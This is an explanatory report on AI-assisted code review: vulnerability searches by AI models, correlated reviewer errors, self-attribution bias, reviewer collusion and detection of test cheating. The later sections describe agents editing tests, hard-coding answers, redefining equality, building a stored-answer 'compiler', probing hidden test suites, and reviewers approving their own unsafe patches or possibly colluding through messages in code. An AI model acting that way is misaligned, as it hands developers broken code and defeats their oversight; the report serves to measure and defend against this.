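The confirmed findings suggest which flaws AI models still leave in the code they write. The largest group, 21%, could let somebody overload a server or run up a large bill, for example because the app set no limit on requests. Another 20% let users see or change things beyond their permissions. These permission flaws made up 11% of the findings in the new apps and 28% in the rewritten one, where access rules had to hold across hundreds of entry points. Of the 23 critical flaws in the new apps, 11 involved secrets, such as default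 keys left in the code.

The new apps rarely had flaws that let attackers insert commands into input, though Theori had expected to find them everywhere. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models handle well-documented flaws better because these are often visible in a single line. Models struggle when they need to understand the whole system, for example to know how many requests a service should expect. That number, like the shop's bank limit, may not appear anywhere in the code.

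The models that wrote the apps left these flaws in, and Xint found them. The test included no planted flaws, so nobody knows how many Xint missed, or whether it tends to miss the same kinds of flaws as those models.

### The large searches of 2026

Three much larger efforts searched software that people had used and reviewed for years. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Mozilla used the same model on Firefox. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI supplied models to engineers at Trail of Bits, who search open-source projects and help repair them.

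| Search | Findings before confirmation | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 22 May | 23,019, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | 1,587 real flaws among 1,752 checked; 1,094 high or critical | 75 of 530 high or critical flaws reported to maintainers |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150, April | Not published | 271 | 271 |
| Patch the Planet, early November | Not published | 2,055 issues | 472 accepted repairs |

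*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six outside security firms did most of the checking, and that about 91% of the findings they and Anthropic assessed were real. Only 62% of those assessed deserved the high or critical rating that Mythos Preview had given them. Anthropic estimates that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming that the other 4,450 findings are confirmed at the same rate as those already checked. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which findings to check first. The Hacker News (2026) gives slightly higher totals than Anthropic, with 1,726 confirmed flaws and 97 repairs, which probably include less severe flaws.

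One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked completely genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it.

The low number of repairs made some people suspicious. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that Anthropic expected the public to trust its claims without the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed a repair would help attackers. It adds that developers were still early in the usual 90 days allowed for a repair, and that many were overloaded. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders still cannot check most of the count.

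Mozilla's figures are easier to trust in one respect, because the people who maintain Firefox judged the findings and shipped the repairs. They rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla rates a flaw high when it causes certain kinds of memory error, and generally doesn't check whether an attack would work. A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over the browser with that flaw alone. Skipping that check saves time and avoids dismissing a dangerous flaw because one attempted attack failed.

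OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that its models produce "a high volume of false positives". In one pipeline, AI judges check each finding twice for signs that it is false, and another step looks for duplicates. Trail of Bits engineers then reproduce the evidence, reassess the severity and review every security issue by hand before reporting it. The 2,055 issues remained after this filtering, so they can't show how accurate the models were.

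In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 issues and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37. Some of these changes added features or testing tools, so not all of the 37, or of the later 472, were vulnerability fixes.

The engineers also looked for flaws in ways other than asking a model to read code. In one case, GPT-5.5-Cyber chose to build a fuzzing system, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, rather than read much of a heavily reviewed library. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that a specialist would have needed two to three weeks. The team also ran different implementations of the same standard on identical inputs and investigated where the results differed. A difference gives the reviewer a specific case to examine without relying on a model's assessment of the code, though it doesn't show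 which program is wrong.

### curl, before and after the models improved

curl is a free tool for transferring data that Apple, among many others, builds into its operating systems. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of AI-written security reports, starting with the bad ones. People sent the project so many plausible but false reports that it stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg describes a change in around March, when the "AI slop" gave way to "high quality chaos".

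Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects gave him a large batch to judge. In November, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity and one medium. Stenberg reports the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found real problems in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of its reports described actual vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Most described problems that no user had ever encountered. Part of the gap exists because curl has become stricter about classifying minor flaws as vulnerabilities.

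Anthropic reports that 91% of the findings its model rated high or critical in its own scan were vulnerabilities, as judged by hired experts and Anthropic itself. This measures something different from the curl results, which concerned minor flaws, where it is harder to tell a bug from a vulnerability. Still, a team comparing scanners should ask who judged the findings and what they counted as correct.

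The completely wrong report warned of a vulnerability in curl code that was correct, and its proposed repair would have introduced that vulnerability. A coding agent that applied the repair without testing it would have made curl less secure. Some other proposed repairs were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves.

### How many flaws are left?

The searches found flaws that people had missed for many years. Mozilla lists bugs that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years, and one in code that its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. OpenAI reports a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that could have given an ordinary user full control of the machine.

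But people find old flaws too. In December 2024, before any of these searches, the typical curl vulnerability had existed for just over seven years when the project fixed it, according to daniel.haxx.se. A flaw's age shows only that earlier reviewers missed it. Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The change in quantity was more striking, with Mozilla fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20–30 in a typical month of 2025.

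We can't tell what share of the flaws AI caught in these searches, because no recall on a known set of flaws was reported for any of them. Mozilla's figures suggest the share was well below 100%. Of its 423 bugs, 41 came from outside reports and about 37 from other internal methods such as fuzzing. The AI search might have found some of these later, and some of the outside reporters may have used AI themselves, but the AI search had not made other methods redundant.

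curl's year gives a clearer warning. Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability there in early May, which might have suggested that little was left to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after that discovery produced 18 vulnerabilities for one release, the oldest dating back 25 years. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced another 22, without saying who or what had found them. One earned curl's "high" rating, which the project had given only twice since 2021. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* counts nine in each of the two previous years.

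Some of curl's new vulnerabilities may be in recent code, so the May search may not have missed all of them, but the 25-year-old flaw was certainly there at the time. Trail of Bits quotes a project maintainer who similarly says that Patch the Planet found old security bugs that several audits and "an extensive LLM bug finding campaign" had missed. The company chose which comments to publish, so this shows that such misses happen, but not how common they are.

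Models have improved quickly at this work. In 2025, SRLabs reported that AI tools had missed most of the critical vulnerabilities that its auditors found, particularly those that spanned several files. By April 2026, Mozilla said that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. However, a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many examples of each, and Mozilla said in May that Firefox still contained undiscovered bugs.

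A team can plant flaws to estimate what share of flaws its own searches find. It can also search new code sooner. Of five exploitable flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in Chrome's JavaScript engine, three were discovered and fixed within days of being introduced. Mozilla plans to run its search on changes as developers add them, and expects this to work at least as well as searching file by file.

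Mozilla is optimistic that defenders can eventually find all the flaws in a program like Firefox, because people designed it in parts they can reason about. It warns that this may stop being true as AI writes more of the code. If programs become too complicated for people to understand, the difficulty of finding their flaws could grow at least as fast as AI reviewers improve.

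## Choosing reviewers whose mistakes differ

AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for more than one of them. This is called correlated failure, and it largely determines how much a team gains from each reviewer it adds. When two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, together they would miss only 4% (20% of 20%) if the second caught its usual share of the flaws the first missed. It usually catches a smaller share, so the pair misses more than 4%.

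Engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result. The mathematics they developed applies to code review with little change.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so the chance that a program fails varies from input to input. The paper proves that the programs fail independently only if this chance is the same for every input. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves the equivalent result for methods of finding flaws, such as code review.

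Let θ (theta) be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular flaw. It is near 0 for a flaw the reviewer almost always catches and near 1 for a flaw it almost never catches. The average of θ over all flaws, written E[θ], is the reviewer's overall miss rate. If the reviewer examines the same code twice, in separate runs, it misses a particular flaw both times with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all flaws, this gives:

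P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the 4% that the team expected. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from flaw to flaw. A variance can't be negative, so two runs of the same reviewer can't do better on average than independent reviewers. They do equally well only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose some code contains 100 flaws. The reviewer has a 5% chance of missing each of 80 easier flaws and an 80% chance of missing each of the 20 hard ones. The table shows how many flaws would remain on average.

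| Reviews | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | All flaws left | All flaws left if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 | 4 |
| Three | 0.01 | 10.24 | 10.25 | 0.8 |

Two reviews miss 13% of the flaws, although the team expected them to miss only 4%. The variance of 0.09 accounts for the difference. The first review removes nearly all the easy flaws, so most of the remaining 20 are hard, and the second review catches only 7 of them. The team would need eight reviews to get below 4%.

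A team can estimate the variance by running its reviewer twice on the same seeded flaws. The estimate is the share of flaws that both runs missed minus the product of the two miss rates. If each run misses 20 of 100 flaws and 13 of these are the same, the estimate is 0.13 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. If both runs miss the same 20, the second run caught no flaws that the first had missed.

Counting flaws can also exaggerate what a second reviewer contributes, because some flaws hardly ever cause failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of IBM systems in which a third of the flaws found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A second reviewer that found many flaws like these would barely improve the software. The same mathematics works if each flaw is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, so a team can weight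 its seeded flaws this way, or by the harm they would do.

### How much a different reviewer can help

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams write by different methods. Applied to two different reviewers, A and B, their result is:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Since a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two reviewers can miss the same flaw less often than they would if their misses were independent.

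Suppose that 20 of the 100 flaws are hard for A and 20 are hard for B, with the same miss rates as before. Each still misses 20% of the flaws when working alone, but the number that both miss depends on how many flaws are hard for both.

| Flaws that are hard for both | Flaws that both miss, on average |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13 |
| 10 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.75 |

A reviewer that is much worse than A can still be a better partner for it than a second run of A. Suppose reviewer C misses 45% of the flaws that A finds easy but only 20% of those that A finds hard. C misses 40% of all flaws, twice as many as A, yet A and C together miss only 5%, compared with 13% for two runs of A. A team that picks its second reviewer by individual score would reject C. The formula leaves out false alarms, though, and C would be a poor choice if it raised too many.

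Littlewood and Miller's theory distinguishes diversity that arises by chance from diversity that managers force, for example by making one team use a different programming language. Littlewood and colleagues think it may be rare in practice for programs to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They consider real gains more plausible when looking for flaws, because a team can choose methods that target different kinds of flaw.

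### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

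Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 130 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs had limited precision, so it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. The faults that Knight and Leveson describe as unique to one program were more like slips, such as typing the wrong variable.

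Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch most slips and leave behind the misunderstandings that many programmers share. Similarly, the first reviewer in a code review removes the easy flaws and leaves the harder ones. In Knight and Leveson's study, differences in background did little to prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

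The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for less than a year. The longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. They concluded only that calculations which assume versions fail independently can overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

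Evidence from industry doesn't show how large the benefit is. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write that Airbus used diverse software in several families of aircraft, and that nobody had reported a catastrophic failure of such a system due to its software design. But too little data was public to determine how much the diversity had contributed. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps expose mistakes in the requirements.

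Cost was another obstacle, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with them. Language models have also made extra reviews cheaper, but these help only to the extent that the reviewing models make different mistakes.

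### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most studies of shared mistakes test models on exam questions instead of code. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that would occur by chance. If the models give only yes-or-no verdicts, for example on whether a patch is correct, it reduces to:

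k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of patches correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of patches and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent reviewers would, and 1 means they always agree.

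Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models answering multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. If the trend also holds for code, a team that upgrades both of its reviewers could have each miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of those flaws could be missed by both.

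They also tested whether similarity affects how a model judges another model's work. Nine models judged whether free-text answers from a range of other models were correct, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more like itself, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. In code review, this bias could make a reviewer too lenient with an author model similar to itself.

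*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of exam results, covering 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

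Switching to another developer's model made only a small difference in this study. Other things being equal, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set, and about 7 points more often on the second. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

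But this measure counts only how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A reviewer can miss a flaw in only one way, by not reporting it, so a team needs to know how often both reviewers miss the same flaw, which this measure doesn't show.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events. He calls them "a single oracle with noise", which probably overstates their similarity. He calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast probability, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without making any particular mistake. All three models are also old.

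None of these three studies tested code review, but results given earlier in this report allow a rough check. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from human review comments, each of the four AI reviewers passed between 20% and 32% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, about 69% of the tests would have been passed by at least one reviewer. The actual figure was 41%, so all four failed the same test much more often than independent reviewers would have.

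Some of that overlap may come from how the benchmark scores reviews. Despite the overlap, combining the four tools raised the pass rate about 9 percentage points above that of the best one. Yang and colleagues gained only about 5 points by merging five reviews from a single model. The two benchmarks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results fit the theory that different reviewers add more than repeated runs of one, though less than independent reviewers would.

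Improving each reviewer in a pair can also make the two more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for multi-version programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. Tuning two AI reviewers on the same set of seeded flaws could have a similar effect.

### When a model judges its own work

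Many coding agents check their own changes before submitting them, in the same conversation in which they made them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes models more lenient. The paper defines the bias as a model's tendency to judge an action more correct or less risky when the prompt implies that the action is its own.

A conversation with a language model consists of turns by the user and turns by the assistant, which is the model. The researchers asked for ratings of the same work in different positions:

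- In the baseline, the work appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and nothing implies that the model wrote it.
- In the previous-turn format, the work appears in an earlier turn by the assistant, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.

The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper gives the number as ten but lists eleven, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one test, the models wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated them for correctness. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get plenty of faulty patches. They used the benchmark's tests to determine which patches worked.

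The ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the baseline format, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. This means a random faulty patch outranked a random working one about 1% of the time in the baseline format and 11% of the time in the same-turn format. These figures appear to come from one comparison involving GPT-5's patches, not from an average over all the models.

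The models' ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a stricter pass mark can't fully correct the problem.

In a second test, on security, the researchers planted unsafe instructions in code comments that looked like maintainers' notes, such as an instruction to write a database query open to SQL injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

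The largest swings in ratings occurred when models used email and other tools. In one simulation, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not in others.

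Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Ratings on a ten-point scale typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the baseline prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Hiding the author's name would therefore help little if the reviewer still had the earlier conversation. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help either.

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's work in the same formats. In the correctness test, the AUROC for another model's patches stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. If people or another model wrote the seeded flaws in a test, a reviewer could therefore score very well on it and still be too lenient with its own patches in everyday use. A team that relies on self-review should also test the model on faulty code that it wrote in the same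 session.

A simple remedy is to copy the change into a new conversation, as part of the user's turn, and ask for the review there. This takes somewhat more computation, because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse earlier work. Khullar and colleagues used simple datasets and prompts, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in long coding sessions, or when a model does something seriously harmful of its own accord.

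Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs when it chooses among alternatives, whereas self-attribution bias changes its judgement of one fixed piece of work. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable and favour outputs from models in their own family. Some self-preference is harmless, because a strong model may pick its own answer when that answer is better.

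A new conversation doesn't remove self-preference, since the code is just as familiar to the model there. A team can measure self-preference by comparing how often a reviewer approves faulty patches from its own model and equally faulty patches from other models, all in new conversations. To measure self-attribution bias, the team can compare the reviewer's verdicts on the same patch in a new conversation and in the one where the model wrote it.

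### Could the reviewers collude?

The failures described so far can happen without intent, but a colluding reviewer notices a flaw and deliberately doesn't report it. Making the reviewer better at finding flaws wouldn't help.

Drexler proposes using many systems that differ from each other to make collusion hard. This would also help a team avoid correlated failure.

The mathematics is similar, but θ is now the chance that a reviewer stays silent about sabotage. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, at least one reports it 83% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance stays at 30%, however many copies the team runs. The copies wouldn't need to communicate to make the same decision. Khullar and colleagues mention that researchers worry a misaligned model might stay silent whenever it infers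 that another copy of itself took the action it is judging.

Their own results suggest that a model can approve its own unsafe patch without colluding. The models they tested were very unlikely to be plotting anything, and the leniency largely disappeared in a new conversation. A team that catches a reviewer approving bad work by its own model should therefore repeat the review in a new conversation before concluding that the model is colluding. Showing that the model has no hidden aims also doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

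A more basic objection to having AI systems police each other is that catching deception takes the same skills as taking part in it. A reviewer has to reason about how another system might deceive people and what those people would notice. Training reviewers to do this better might therefore make any collusion more dangerous. One compromise is to use such reviewers only where a change calls for them, and to leave as much checking as possible to tools that can't reason about other systems. For example, an AI model might write a proof that the refund code meets a requirement, and a small conventional program could check each step by fixed rules.

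Many reviewers offer little protection if they can communicate and coordinate, and a team shouldn't assume its agents are isolated just because it designed them to be.

Complete isolation isn't possible in code review, because the reviewer has to read what the author model wrote. An author model could leave a message for the reviewer in a code comment, a variable name or the description of the change. The planted comments in Khullar and colleagues' experiment show that text in a codebase can steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Reviewers could also pass messages to each other through shared files or comments on the pull request.

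A team can reduce these risks by giving each reviewer its own temporary workspace and recording everything it reads and writes. The team can also plant a harmless request to approve the change and check whether it affects the reviewer's verdict.

### Choosing a second reviewer

Starting the review in a new conversation is the easiest improvement, and every team can make it the default. It gives the reviewer a fairer view of the code but no new knowledge. If the author model missed that the shop's payments system stores amounts in cents, a copy of it may miss that too, even in a new conversation.

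A reviewing model from another developer may have different knowledge from the model that wrote the code. It should also reduce self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, and it avoids relying on copies of one model to report each other. OpenAI gives up these advantages by using one underlying model as both author and reviewer. But models from different companies share many mistakes, so a team should measure what the second model adds before paying for it.

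A team can choose a second reviewer by running each candidate on the seeded flaws that its present reviewer missed and picking the one that finds the most, as long as the false alarms are tolerable. The team should also rerun its present reviewer as a candidate, since a second attempt will find some flaws by luck. Small differences in a small test may be due to chance. If a pair of reviewers misses 13 of 100 flaws, the margin of error is about 7 either way, so a pair that misses 10 may not be better. The team needs to repeat the test when either model changes.

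Giving reviewers different information can help even if they use the same model. Adding more models wouldn't have caught the faulty condition in the Selenium task, because they would all have read the same misleading description and code comment. A team could give one reviewer the full description and another only the original request and the code, with the comments removed. The second reviewer would lose useful context and might raise more false alarms, a drawback similar to the one Boeing wanted to avoid.

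Small changes in circumstances can sometimes be enough to make mistakes differ. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software in slightly different states. The system survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many faults appeared only in particular states. In another experiment, rerunning a program on a slightly altered input avoided some faults almost every time and others almost never. These were failures of running programs, not of reviewers, but a team could easily try something similar by showing the same model the files in a different order, or asking it a different question, and counting how many new flaws it finds.

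Checks that don't rely on an AI model's judgement differ most from AI reviewers. A test that issues a $6 refund would expose a mix-up between dollars and cents, even if every AI reviewer had approved the code. A proof can go further and show that no single refund above $500 ever goes through without approval. These checks may miss many flaws that AI reviewers find easily, such as a confusing approval screen. They can still complement AI reviewers, just as reviewer C complemented A.

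These checks are only as different as the people or models that write them. If the author model misunderstood the request, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding, so a team should have another person or model write the tests from the original request without seeing the code. A proof has the same weakness because it covers only the statement somebody chose to prove. The proof about single refunds would hold even if the shop paid out $900 as two refunds of $450.

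A team could also have two models write the refund code separately and compare the results on thousands of random orders. Any disagreement would probably mean that one of them has a flaw. Agreement is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because both versions could contain the same mistake. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two students' programs that both compared cosines instead of angles could agree on the same wrong answer.

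## Detecting code that cheats its tests

Test cheating is probably the kind of misalignment people see most often in coding agents, partly because of how developers train them. During training, a program runs tests on each of the model's attempts at a task and rewards the model if the attempt passes. The reward is the same whether the model did the task or found another way to pass. When a task is too hard for the model, cheating may be the only way to get the reward.

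Tests put similar pressure on agents in everyday use. A developer may ask an agent to keep revising code until the tests pass, then not have time to read all of it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that the test suite then becomes both the agent's target and the only check on its work. Unlike an agent that commits sabotage, one that cheats may intend no harm, but the developer still gets code that doesn't do the job.

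### The main forms of test cheating

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to recognise by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They took tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore disobeyed the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of multi-file tasks.

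The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one check and added a comment to justify the change.
- They wrote special cases, which recognise a test's input and return the answer that the test expects. The refund code that handled only the three amounts in its tests is an example.
- They kept count. When a test demanded two different answers to the same question, one program gave the first answer on the first call and the other on the second.
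- They changed what "equal" means. GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched whatever text a test compared it with.

On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each cheating method in more than 14% of the cases where they cheated, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Locking the test files would therefore stop most cheating by some models but not by others.

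Agents can also weaken tests in less obvious ways. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* advises reviewers to look closely at skipped tests, altered checks and mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a system. If the author model replaced the shop's approval service with a mock that approves everything, tests of large refunds could pass even if the real service didn't work.

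Some shortcuts are harder to classify. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. Some agents wrote code that solved small inputs properly but returned the same fixed answer for all large ones. The researchers call this a heuristic solution and count it as misaligned behaviour, but not as clear cheating. GPT-5, acting as judge, classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as cheating under the strict definition, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

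### How to check a change

A team's best protection is a second set of tests that the author model never sees. Another person or model should write them before the author model starts work. For the refund feature, one test might combine several rules by having a manager use the bulk script to approve two refunds on the same order, one of which the manager requested.

The team should run the hidden tests on a separate system after the author model has finished. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

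In ImpossibleBench, hiding every test cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing or the other tricks. A team can therefore let the author model read one set of tests, restore the original copies before scoring, and keep another set hidden.

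The next step is to compare the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

If the refund code passes all 50 visible tests but only 12 of 20 hidden ones, its pass rate falls from 100% to 60%. This gap of 40 percentage points is a reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove cheating. In EvilGenie, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven cheated, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

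The comparison also misses some cheating. Claude Code stored answers for three of the EvilGenie problems that had sound tests, but two of those programs failed even the visible tests, so they did not show the expected pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. Three of its heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

A team should also test the tests by removing a required behaviour. Republic World's example is a refund feature with the same $500 limit. If somebody deletes the manager-approval check, at least one test should fail. If all the tests still pass, they never checked approval, or something such as a mock prevented them from detecting the deletion. This finds weak tests, but it won't reveal hard-coded answers.

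An AI reviewer should read both the change and the agent's record of work, including its commands, edits, failed attempts and any written reasoning. The record can show what the finished code doesn't, such as that the agent read the expected answers from a test file before writing its solution. The reviewer should account for every change to a test, a mock or the test settings, and check the agent's explanations against the original request.

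An agent's written reasoning may not mention that it is cheating, so *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasoning the agent needs. According to *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the method cuts the reasoning short, forces an answer and checks how much reward that answer would earn. A high reward after very little reasoning suggests a shortcut. The method is called TRACE, but is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name discussed below.

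Teams can also reduce cheating by changing the instructions. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loosely worded instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On harder, multi-file tasks, it still cheated 54% of the time with strict wording alone. Giving it the option to end the task and ask for human help cut that to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

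### A compiler made of stored answers

SpecBench compares results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features as real users would, and add no new requirements. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets.

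One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

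Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. But AIDE, the search program that managed the run, favoured whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it chose the table over the compiler. The table below compares both programs with two others that Zhao and colleagues examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (percentage points) |
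|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-answer "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A team that looked only at the visible tests would have ranked the real compiler from Codex's run last, although it was far more useful than the stored answers.

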